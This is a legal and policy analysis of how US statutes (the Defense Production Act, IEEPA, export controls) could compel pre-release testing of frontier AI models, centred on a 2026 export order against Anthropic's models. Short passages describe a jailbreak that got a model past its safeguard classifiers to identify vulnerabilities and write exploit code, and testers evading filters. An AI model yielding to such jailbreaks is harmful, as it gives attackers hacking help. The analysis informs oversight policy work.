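Enforcement against present harms produces trained staff, company records and precedents that officials could use against larger hazards. The best evidence again comes from export control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. When officials became worried about Fable 5, they already had this kind of order available, and companies already understood what it meant.

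Consumer protection offers a less encouraging example. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews in bulk. The settlement banned Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. A new majority later took over the FTC, and the White House told the agency to look for past orders that burdened AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cancels the ban on the ground that the original complaint did not describe a violation. The complaint had not alleged that anybody published a false review. The new majority reasoned that a tool with legitimate uses does not become unlawful just because a customer might use it for fraud.

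The Rytr case left a precedent that favours developers. An FTC lawyer who wants to act against a model that might help a terrorist will now have to explain why Rytr's tool was different. The lawyer could point out that the law weighs harms against benefits and that an epidemic does more harm than a fake review, but the argument would still be harder to make than if nobody had sued Rytr.

A further objection is that near-term enforcement uses up attention and political goodwill. An agency may have only a few people who understand AI, and if they spend the year on fake reviews, they can't work on weapons. LawAI worried in 2024 that the FTC's divisive reputation could polarise AI safety and make bipartisan legislation harder.

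LawAI's worry was a forecast, and the evidence since then is mixed. The reversal over Rytr fits it to some extent, because a minor case gave the agency's critics a convenient example of overreach. But the administration that abandoned the Rytr order also took Anthropic's models offline, so its hostility to consumer enforcement evidently did not extend to national security. California, New York and Illinois also passed laws about catastrophic risk in roughly the period when state attorneys general were pursuing OpenAI over injuries to chatbot users. We still don't know what the same officials would have achieved if they had ignored the smaller cases. The objection seems most plausible within a single agency, where the same few people would have to do both jobs, and less plausible across agencies, since the Commerce staff who write export letters would not have worked on fake reviews anyway.

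### A model that helps with a pathogen

A company in California plans to release a new model on Thursday. On Tuesday its biologists report that the model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. In their trials, people with ordinary laboratory training failed at harmless stand-in tasks with only the internet, but most of them succeeded with the model. The company has filters, but its testers got around them in an afternoon. It employs engineers from Britain and India and sells to customers in sixty countries. It has made no public claims about biology, and nobody has been hurt.

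On Wednesday, the day before release, the main obstacle is that no official knows about the report. The federal government could demand it under the Defense Production Act, if the Act is in force. The Center for American Progress's *The White House* suggests that the Act's subpoena power may be the government's best chance to look inside some models. The power also extends to inspecting a company's premises. But an official would need a reason to ask this company that week. Suppose one of the biologists calls Washington.

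The Commerce Department then has the strongest option, which is to send an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person uses the model. The catch-all rule on biological weapons would be a more natural basis for the letter than the military intelligence rule that, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce chose in June. Commerce could also name the dangerous outputs, since unpublished instructions for producing certain viruses are already export-controlled. The company might object that using a model is not an export. It might also dispute the biologists' findings, because a model's help with a bioweapon is harder to measure than its ability to break into a computer. Winning either argument would take longer than a day. If the company can't tell which users are foreign, it will probably postpone the release for everyone.

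The Justice Department could try using the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which makes it a crime to knowingly assist a foreign state or any organisation in developing a biological weapon. The government can ask a court to stop such assistance in advance, even if there is no foreign customer. LawAI thinks that releasing a sufficiently dangerous model could arguably qualify as assistance, but it knows of no precedent and doubts that courts would accept the argument. Tuesday's report proves that the company knew what its model could do, but not that it knew of anyone who wanted to use it that way.

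The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would require a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and this one comes from California. The Center for American Progress proposed in 2024 that officials explore whether a model's dependence on foreign-made chips would be enough. By that standard a great many American products would be foreign threats. The other levers offer less:

| Lever | Wednesday, before release | Friday, after release |
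|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | No deception to attack. An unfairness claim must show likely injury to consumers and get past the Rytr reasoning | The same claim, with somewhat better evidence if users are already getting past the filters |
| Privacy enforcement | Nothing, unless the company also mishandled personal data | The same. An authority might suspend the chatbot in one country for an unrelated reason |
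| Charity law | If a charity controls the company, an attorney general can object that the release betrays its purpose | The attorney general can seek conditions on later releases |
| Government purchasing | Agencies can threaten to withhold business, or enforce a safety clause if the contract has one | Agencies can cancel contracts, but other customers keep the model |
| Private lawsuits | No injured plaintiff | Still no injured plaintiff |

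By Friday, much depends on how the company released the model. If it kept the model on its own servers, Commerce can send the letter a day late and the company can switch the model off, as Anthropic did, but anyone who obtained instructions on Thursday will still have them. The company may also owe penalties for sending controlled information to foreign users, which gives the next developer a reason to be more careful.

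If the company has published the weights, the letter comes too late, because the exemption for published software probably applies and other people now have copies. Even on Wednesday, an order against publication would have faced a First Amendment challenge, since courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that restricted publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government may have a better case with model weights, because they instruct a computer and no human can read them.

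After publication, officials can still make it harder for someone to turn the model's instructions into a living virus. For example, the Biden administration used conditions on federal research money to encourage DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers. Screening addresses the risk indirectly, and it would also help against an attacker who had never used AI. But the Belfer Center warns that screening isn't binding on the whole private market, so an attacker may be able to order from a company that doesn't screen.

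## Whether national security statutes can compel testing before release

The Defense Production Act is in force but will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. Its last long term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since passed only short extensions. The Act lapsed once, from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The December expiration date comes from a stopgap funding law that the President signed on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension is a single sentence in the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

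A developer might therefore be able to avoid an order it disliked under the Act by waiting for the next lapse. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. A House bill that would extend the Act to September 2031 passed committee 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate companion when the Congressional Research Service published *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) in August. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

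The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally had seven titles. The power to requisition property might have been the most useful against a dangerous model, but Congress let it expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, labour disputes and credit. The remaining powers give the government much less control over a model's release.

### Priority orders and allocation

Under Title I, the President can move a government contract to the front of a company's queue, make companies accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. Agencies use the first power regularly, including for software. During the pandemic, officials used it to get masks and ventilators made on a government timetable.

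Allocation is much rarer. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. LawAI reports that nobody has used the power since the Cold War ended, but *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) counts the redirection of vaccines and test kits during the pandemic as a use. Both sources agree that the power's limits are uncertain.

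In each of these cases, the government wanted more of something or wanted it sooner. The same was true when Trump invoked the Act for munitions in June 2026 and for oil in October (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). A testing requirement would instead delay a product that the company is ready to sell.

The government could place a priority order for early access to the Californian company's new model, which gives substantial help with a pathogen, so that its own biologists could test the model before anyone else used it. But Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, and an unreleased model arguably fits that description. Commerce can override this rule, but the company would still only have to serve the government first. It could release the model to the public an hour later, before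 the biologists had finished testing it.

An allocation order with conditions would come closer to a real testing requirement. LawAI imagines the government ordering developers that fail a set of safety requirements to prioritize work other than dangerous models. The government could also steer scarce chips towards developers that pass. Official guidance on Title I supports this idea because it covers protection against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and "catastrophic disasters", which are roughly what people fear from frontier models. LawAI nevertheless calls such an order "unprecedentedly aggressive" and thinks it unlikely.

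A further condition fits AI models poorly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President has to find that the material in question is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that the government can't otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The President could have found this for masks in 2020, and might be able to for advanced chips now, but scarcity isn't the concern with a model that can help someone grow a pathogen.

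The House bill would further narrow Title I by limiting its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Subsidies and loans under Title III could carry safety conditions too, but the conditions would bind only companies that took the money.

### Compelled information

Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the Act. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it to survey industries that matter for defence. As of 2024, according to LawAI, the bureau had last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

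President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the power much more ambitiously. It required companies that were developing "dual-use" models, or intended to, to report on training, weight security, adversarial testing, and who owned and held the weights. Unlike the earlier one-time surveys, these reports were to continue indefinitely. Commerce was already collecting them by late January 2024.

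*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes Biden's order as having required companies to test their models, which slightly overstates what it did. The order required companies to report the results of adversarial testing but did not require them to do any, so a company that had run no tests could comply by reporting that it had no results. It also gave nobody the power to hold back a model whose results were alarming, so a company could report those results and still release the model.

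Reporting still has some value. A large company would probably run some tests to avoid the embarrassment of having no results to report. More importantly, the bureau that collects the information also administers export controls, so it could quickly restrict foreign access if a result were alarming.

Commerce might make the novel argument that the section lets government testers inspect a model by using it, in the way that a safety inspector may switch on a machine. Ball and Frazier describe the section as covering the inspection of a company's "books, records and properties". A model is a company's property, and an inspector can't learn much about it without running it.

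The main objection to using section 705 of the Defense Production Act to compel testing before release is that the section exists to help the government administer the rest of the Act. Ball and Frazier call Title VII, which contains the section, a "potpourri" of supporting provisions, and think it should be used to find weak points in supply chains.

Critics of Biden's order had made a blunter version of this objection, arguing that the Act concerns production rather than restriction and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI finds both arguments "legally dubious", and on the reporting duty it seems right, since a company that files a report remains free to build and sell whatever it likes. But LawAI concedes that the order was unusual for peacetime. In 1992 the first President Bush remarked that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately"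 on business owners. His remark doesn't bind a court, but a judge might find it useful.

The courts never settled the matter. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could issue the same demand as long as the Act was in force at the time.

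### Agreements between competitors

Rival developers may face antitrust suits if they agree not to release any model until it has passed a common biology test. Section 708 lets the President approve voluntary agreements that help the national defence, and gives companies that act under them a defence against civil and criminal antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such agreements to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even set a pace for the growth of training runs. It thinks fear of antitrust enforcement has kept them from doing so.

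Section 708 is also one of the few parts of the Act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Trump may have relied on it for munitions. His June memorandum found conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports, and section 708 calls for a finding in much the same words.

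However, Section 708 compels nobody. If four developers joined the agreement and a fifth stayed out, the fifth could release its model while the others were still testing. More thorough tests would give it a bigger head start.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

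Rozenshtein argues that how the law applies depends on what the Pentagon wanted. If it wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions, the government could say that this was an existing product on different terms, and could point to the President's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude with the restrictions to everyone, so Claude without them is a product it doesn't make. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive, but thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

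Or the Pentagon might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. This looks much more like a demand for a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order things a company doesn't ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, finds no clear statement of that in the text. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger position.

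Hegseth may not have needed to win this argument, because violating an order under the Act can be a crime. A company would probably obey under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. Other leading developers had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, which fits poorly with the idea that its product was indispensable.

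The episode should worry people who hope to use the Act for safety. A broad reading of "upon such conditions" would let one president require a biology test and let the next order a model's safeguards removed. It's also quite possible that a judge who believed the Act concerns production rather than restriction would uphold Hegseth's demand, at least about contract terms, and strike down a testing order. The Pentagon was a customer demanding a service for defence, which is close to what Congress had in mind in 1950, while a testing order would hold back a commercial product from the public.

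### Emergency powers

By LawAI's count, presidents have relied solely or mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976. IEEPA covers only transactions with a foreign element and emergencies that come at least substantially from abroad.

Besides the Defense Production Act, Biden's executive order relied on IEEPA, using an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. The rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any transaction that could let one of them train a model useful for cyberattacks. This drew much less criticism than the demand on American developers. The rule would have helped the government find out who was training dangerous models abroad, but it would not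 have required anyone to test them.

A more direct use of emergency powers would be to require a safety evaluation before American developers sell model subscriptions abroad. For a model that is good at hacking, an official could argue that the emergency declared in 2015 already covers the danger. For a model that helps with pathogens, the President would probably need to declare a new emergency and explain what was foreign about the threat.

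The president would also have to get past IEEPA's exemption for "information or informational materials". Federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA because of this exemption (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). The exemption covers indirect regulation too. Foreign subscribers pay a chatbot company mainly for text, so requiring the company to pass a test before it may send any text looks like at least indirect regulation of information. The government could answer that it was regulating a service, and that Congress did not mean to protect material like a working cyberattack. That answer seems stronger for a model that carries out the attack itself than for one that explains how to do it.

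Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 grants a more drastic power. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President may close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids over more than five miles. Congress had radio in mind, but LawAI observes that the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres that developers use, if the systems running on them can help with navigation. The government would have to defend that reading in court, by arguing that a data centre counts as a navigational aid because a chatbot running on it can give directions.

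Even if that worked, section 606(c) does not let the President order a test. The President could threaten to close a data centre unless the developer tested its models, but the threat would be far out of proportion to the request, since the data centre might also serve hospitals and banks. LawAI reports that no president has used the section and considers its use for AI unlikely.

### The major questions doctrine after the tariff case

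Four days before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. Read narrowly, the ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for a testing requirement, because requiring a company to test its product before selling it abroad is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "regulate" than charging a tariff is.

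The reasoning could do more damage than the result. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress, but they did not have a majority for it. The Court's three liberal justices reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and declined to use the doctrine. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented.

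The justices also disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine applies to foreign affairs. Kavanaugh argued that it doesn't apply there or in national security, because Congress usually means to give presidents wide discretion in those fields. Gorsuch focused on whether the Constitution gives the underlying power to Congress or to the President. If the power belongs to Congress, as the tariff power does, he thought a foreign setting doesn't change that, although he allowed that the doctrine might sometimes "speak with less force" abroad. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* (Troutner, 2026) points out that Roberts wrote only that a foreign affairs exception "makes little sense when it comes to tariffs". Whether the exception exists in other cases remains open.

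A president who ordered tests under the Defense Production Act would probably invoke national security, so Kavanaugh's version of the exception would help him most. His case would be weaker under Gorsuch's approach, because Congress regulates commerce and the President has no independent power to decide what an American company may sell to other Americans. He might claim some independent power over a model with direct military uses, such as one that can break into weapons systems. Del Terzo draws a similar line for chips, where the President's case is stronger for military technology than for civilian. Most frontier models have both military and civilian uses, so the line is hard to apply.

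Barrett treats the major questions doctrine as part of reading a statute in context, so she would also consider practice and history. Kavanaugh lists four clues for spotting a major questions problem that are useful here, though Gorsuch denies that they form a checklist: whether officials are using an old statute in an unorthodox way, whether earlier presidents claimed the same power, whether the agency is acting outside its usual business, and whether the statutory language is obscure or little used.

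A demand for test results under section 705 does fairly well on these four counts. The Act is old, but Biden made almost the same demand, Commerce regularly collects industrial information, and a power to obtain information is not obscure. An allocation order that kept untested models off the market does badly on at least the first two counts. Using section 606(c) to close data centres does badly on all four.

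The size of the order also matters. A duty on a handful of developers to file reports would be much smaller than a tariff on every import, so a court might never reach the doctrine. A licence for every frontier model would affect some of the country's largest companies and nearly everyone who uses their products. An order becomes harder to defend as it gets closer to a real power to block releases, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use these statutes to prevent a catastrophe. The outcome is hard to predict from the lower courts. Troutner notes that one federal appeals judge has read the tariff decision as requiring a clear statement from Congress, while another has already cited the dissent.

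### The First Amendment

Licensing would face a constitutional objection even if Congress clearly authorized it. A rule that forbids publication until an official approves it is called a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any penalty imposed after publication. In the encryption cases of the 1990s, courts applied this suspicion to computer code. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would argue that the government was licensing speech.

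The constitutional objection is weaker for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. LawAI notes that the government can usually restrict non-public proprietary software in much the same way as physical goods. Constitutional protection is therefore probably strongest for open publication, where a mistake is permanent, and weaker for a hosted model that the company could switch off the next day. This is the opposite of what reducing catastrophic risk requires. The government's best reply is that weights are purely functional. This argument would help most with open publication, where the government needs it, but no one can be confident that courts will accept it.

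A company would have a milder objection to a duty to test and report if the government had no power to block release. It could still complain that the government was forcing it to speak, but it could publish whenever it liked.

The First Amendment may also protect decisions about training. Rozenshtein suggests that if these are editorial choices, making Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. A developer that refused to train its model to decline questions about pathogens could make the same argument.

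### Can the President require vetting?

In May 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, the administration was considering a review system in which the government would see new models first. Ball and Frazier argued that the President could not make this compulsory. They quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act because using either would require interpretations that courts would probably reject. They considered the Defense Production Act at more length, but found that making a company hand over a model "does not fit neatly" into any of its powers. They thought a president would struggle to connect vetting a commercial model to a specific defence effort or to the country's industrial capacity.

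The Defense Production Act probably does not let the government require a company to hand over its model and wait for approval. The argument from the Act's original purpose is less convincing, because Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense" since 1950, and LawAI reads the Act as covering a variety of emergencies that have little to do with military production. It is also hard to maintain that frontier models have no direct connection to defense when the Defense Secretary had just threatened to use the same Act to get one.

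LawAI's reading is more permissive, but mostly about information. It thinks section 705 could in theory support a broad range of efforts to track model development, and it considers licensing under Title I conceivable on the text but unlikely in practice. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a president could use LawAI's reading of section 705 to demand every test result a developer has and still be unable, as Ball and Frazier conclude, to delay a model's release. They mainly disagree about whether the government may collect such information for a purpose other than studying the industrial base. The wording of section 705 supports LawAI's position, although the government's long practice of using it for industrial surveys is evidence for Ball and Frazier's.

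Ball and Frazier concluded that the administration should ask developers for a short testing period instead. They thought developers had reasons to agree, but considered whether developers would agree the plan's biggest uncertainty. Their list of statutes did not include export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

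## What the June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models did and did not control

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable's main safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

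Before Fable 5 went on sale, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The model had therefore already been through the kind of testing that most proposals for frontier models include when the Commerce Department took it off the market three days after its release.

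### From the jailbreak to the recall

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and what happened next. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal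 evidence, and that the technique mostly amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "is-informed" letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane, which later represented an Anthropic customer in a suit over the order, estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

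Press accounts of the letter differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that he gave no basis for them. Freifeld and Shepardson report that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named a risk but offered no evidence for it.

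More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that weekend asking him to lift the restrictions. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent him twelve questions, including what evidence he had, what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back, and whether he had tested competing models against the same standard.

Commerce relaxed the order on June 26, but only for Mythos 5. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Anthropic could name every organisation that would use Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

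Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Some Glasswing members waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access beyond the first group of American organisations.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and "future models". Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters.

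Anthropic was more specific in its own announcement the same day. For any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access so that they could test the model and its safeguards before broad release. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for their research, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

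Of Anthropic's commitments, the promise to give the government early access to its models matters most for catastrophic risk, because it applies to future models before their release. It is unclear whether this promise was part of the deal. It appears in Anthropic's announcement, which describes the commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, but reports of Lutnick's letter mention only "protocols". If Anthropic released its next model without giving the government early access, the two sides could disagree about whether it had broken a promise to Lutnick. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed, and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and provides for no hearing or appeal.

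Anthropic also did not promise to hold back a model that did badly in a test. The government can examine the model, but if it objects to what it finds, it has to persuade the company or send another letter.

The agreement did change Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Users now find that Fable refuses more harmless coding requests. The underlying model kept all its abilities, so Mythos 5 remained useful to its approved users.

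### The two legal grounds

Commerce issues its export rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike the Defense Production Act, doesn't need regular renewal. Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power.

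The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the same section requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. A confidential letter sent on a Friday evening does not appear to meet a public notice requirement. Commerce might answer that the word "interim" implies speed, but their question is a good one, and a court would probably have asked it too.

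Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that Commerce issues under the Act. This section lets the department notify a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it finds no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

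The government would need to explain why the order covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian intelligence officer. Its best explanation is probably that spies can open accounts in Canada, though they can also use an American's account, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

Commerce normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly. Its earlier letters on chips dealt with specific foreign buyers, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security. The letter to Anthropic named a specific product but no specific buyer, and Commerce withdrew it without issuing a public rule on AI models.

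### Whether using a model is an export

A foreign user of Fable 5 never received the model, so it is unclear what the export was supposed to be. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control:

| Target | Whom the control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
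| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks | If the filters work, there is little reason to ban all other use |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Commerce has not treated remote use as an export |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. His department had taken a different position for years, in three opinions that it wrote for companies seeking advice. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

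- In 2009 Commerce advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of whatever its customers create and download.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a company therefore needs no licence for foreign IT staff who can see its customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it advised that a customer who uses a program in the cloud, without downloading it, has not received an export of software.

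The 2014 opinion is the closest to the Anthropic case. A law student in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract is using a program on someone else's computer without downloading it. If using accounting software this way isn't an export, Commerce has to explain why using a language model this way is. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on the department's website when Commerce sent the letter.

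Latham & Watkins stresses that the opinions depend on their facts and were not meant as a complete set of rules. A frontier model differs importantly from the software of 2014 because its answers may themselves be technical information of a kind that export law controls. That difference would support restricting some answers, but it gives much less support for banning the model from helping the student with her contract.

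Commerce could also argue that heavy use of a model eventually gives the user something like a copy. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review raises two problems with the argument. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. And the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a chatbot a controlled release.

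Five months before the order, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to give the Commerce Department power over remote access. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" next to exports and transfers throughout the Export Control Reform Act. This would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Most of this would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law the department "has no authority to require a license" for such access.

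This is fairly good evidence against Commerce's position, but it is not conclusive. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what a 2018 statute means. McCormick and the other sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips, and may not have considered chatbots. The bill was still pending in the Senate when Lutnick lifted the order, and it will lapse in January unless the Senate passes it first. Without waiting for the bill, Commerce issued a rule on advanced chips on November 16 that also covers some remote access to computing power in foreign data centres, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. That rule doesn't settle whether asking a finished model a question is an export.

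If the bill passed, a future order like the one in June would be much easier to defend, because Commerce would no longer have to show that typing a question amounts to an export. Such an order would still apply only to foreign persons.

### The abandoned control on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had taken a more conventional approach, putting model weights on the list of controlled items. Of the three possible targets, weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, which it said would have burdened companies and "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the outcome as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

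Thirteen months later the same administration imposed a harsher restriction on one company, Anthropic. The Diffusion Rule would have affected Anthropic if it wanted to send a copy of a controlled model to a data centre abroad. It would not have affected the student in Toronto, because the weights stay on the company's servers when she uses the model. The rule was also published, so developers could work out whether it applied to them.

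The rule would have partly addressed catastrophic risk, because a foreign government or gang that obtained the weights could remove the safeguards, and nobody could switch the copy off. But it did nothing about misuse of a model whose weights stayed where they were, which was what worried officials in June.

With the rule gone, the list had no entry for weights that Commerce could have applied to Fable 5. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could create one by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a temporary control on any model that has them. Developers would then at least know which models were covered. But a company could still build a covered model and sell it at home without a licence, so the control would not limit capability.

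### The lawsuit that ended too soon

Anthropic never challenged the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, had built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so even a perfectly targeted version of the order would have cut them off. Legion sued in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports.

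According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The last claim looks weaker than it would against most agencies, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of Commerce's actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion's strongest claim was probably that remote access is not an export.

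No judge ruled on the order's legality. Lutnick withdrew it a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers complaining that "every company building on American AI faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but she was right that the government's legal theory survived untested.

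The same thing could easily happen again with another short order. Federal courts sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and always ends too quickly to litigate. Because Legion withdrew, we don't know whether a judge would have done so here.

### How the order does on the five tests

The order did best on the third test, since it was binding and carried criminal penalties. Its results on the others were mixed.

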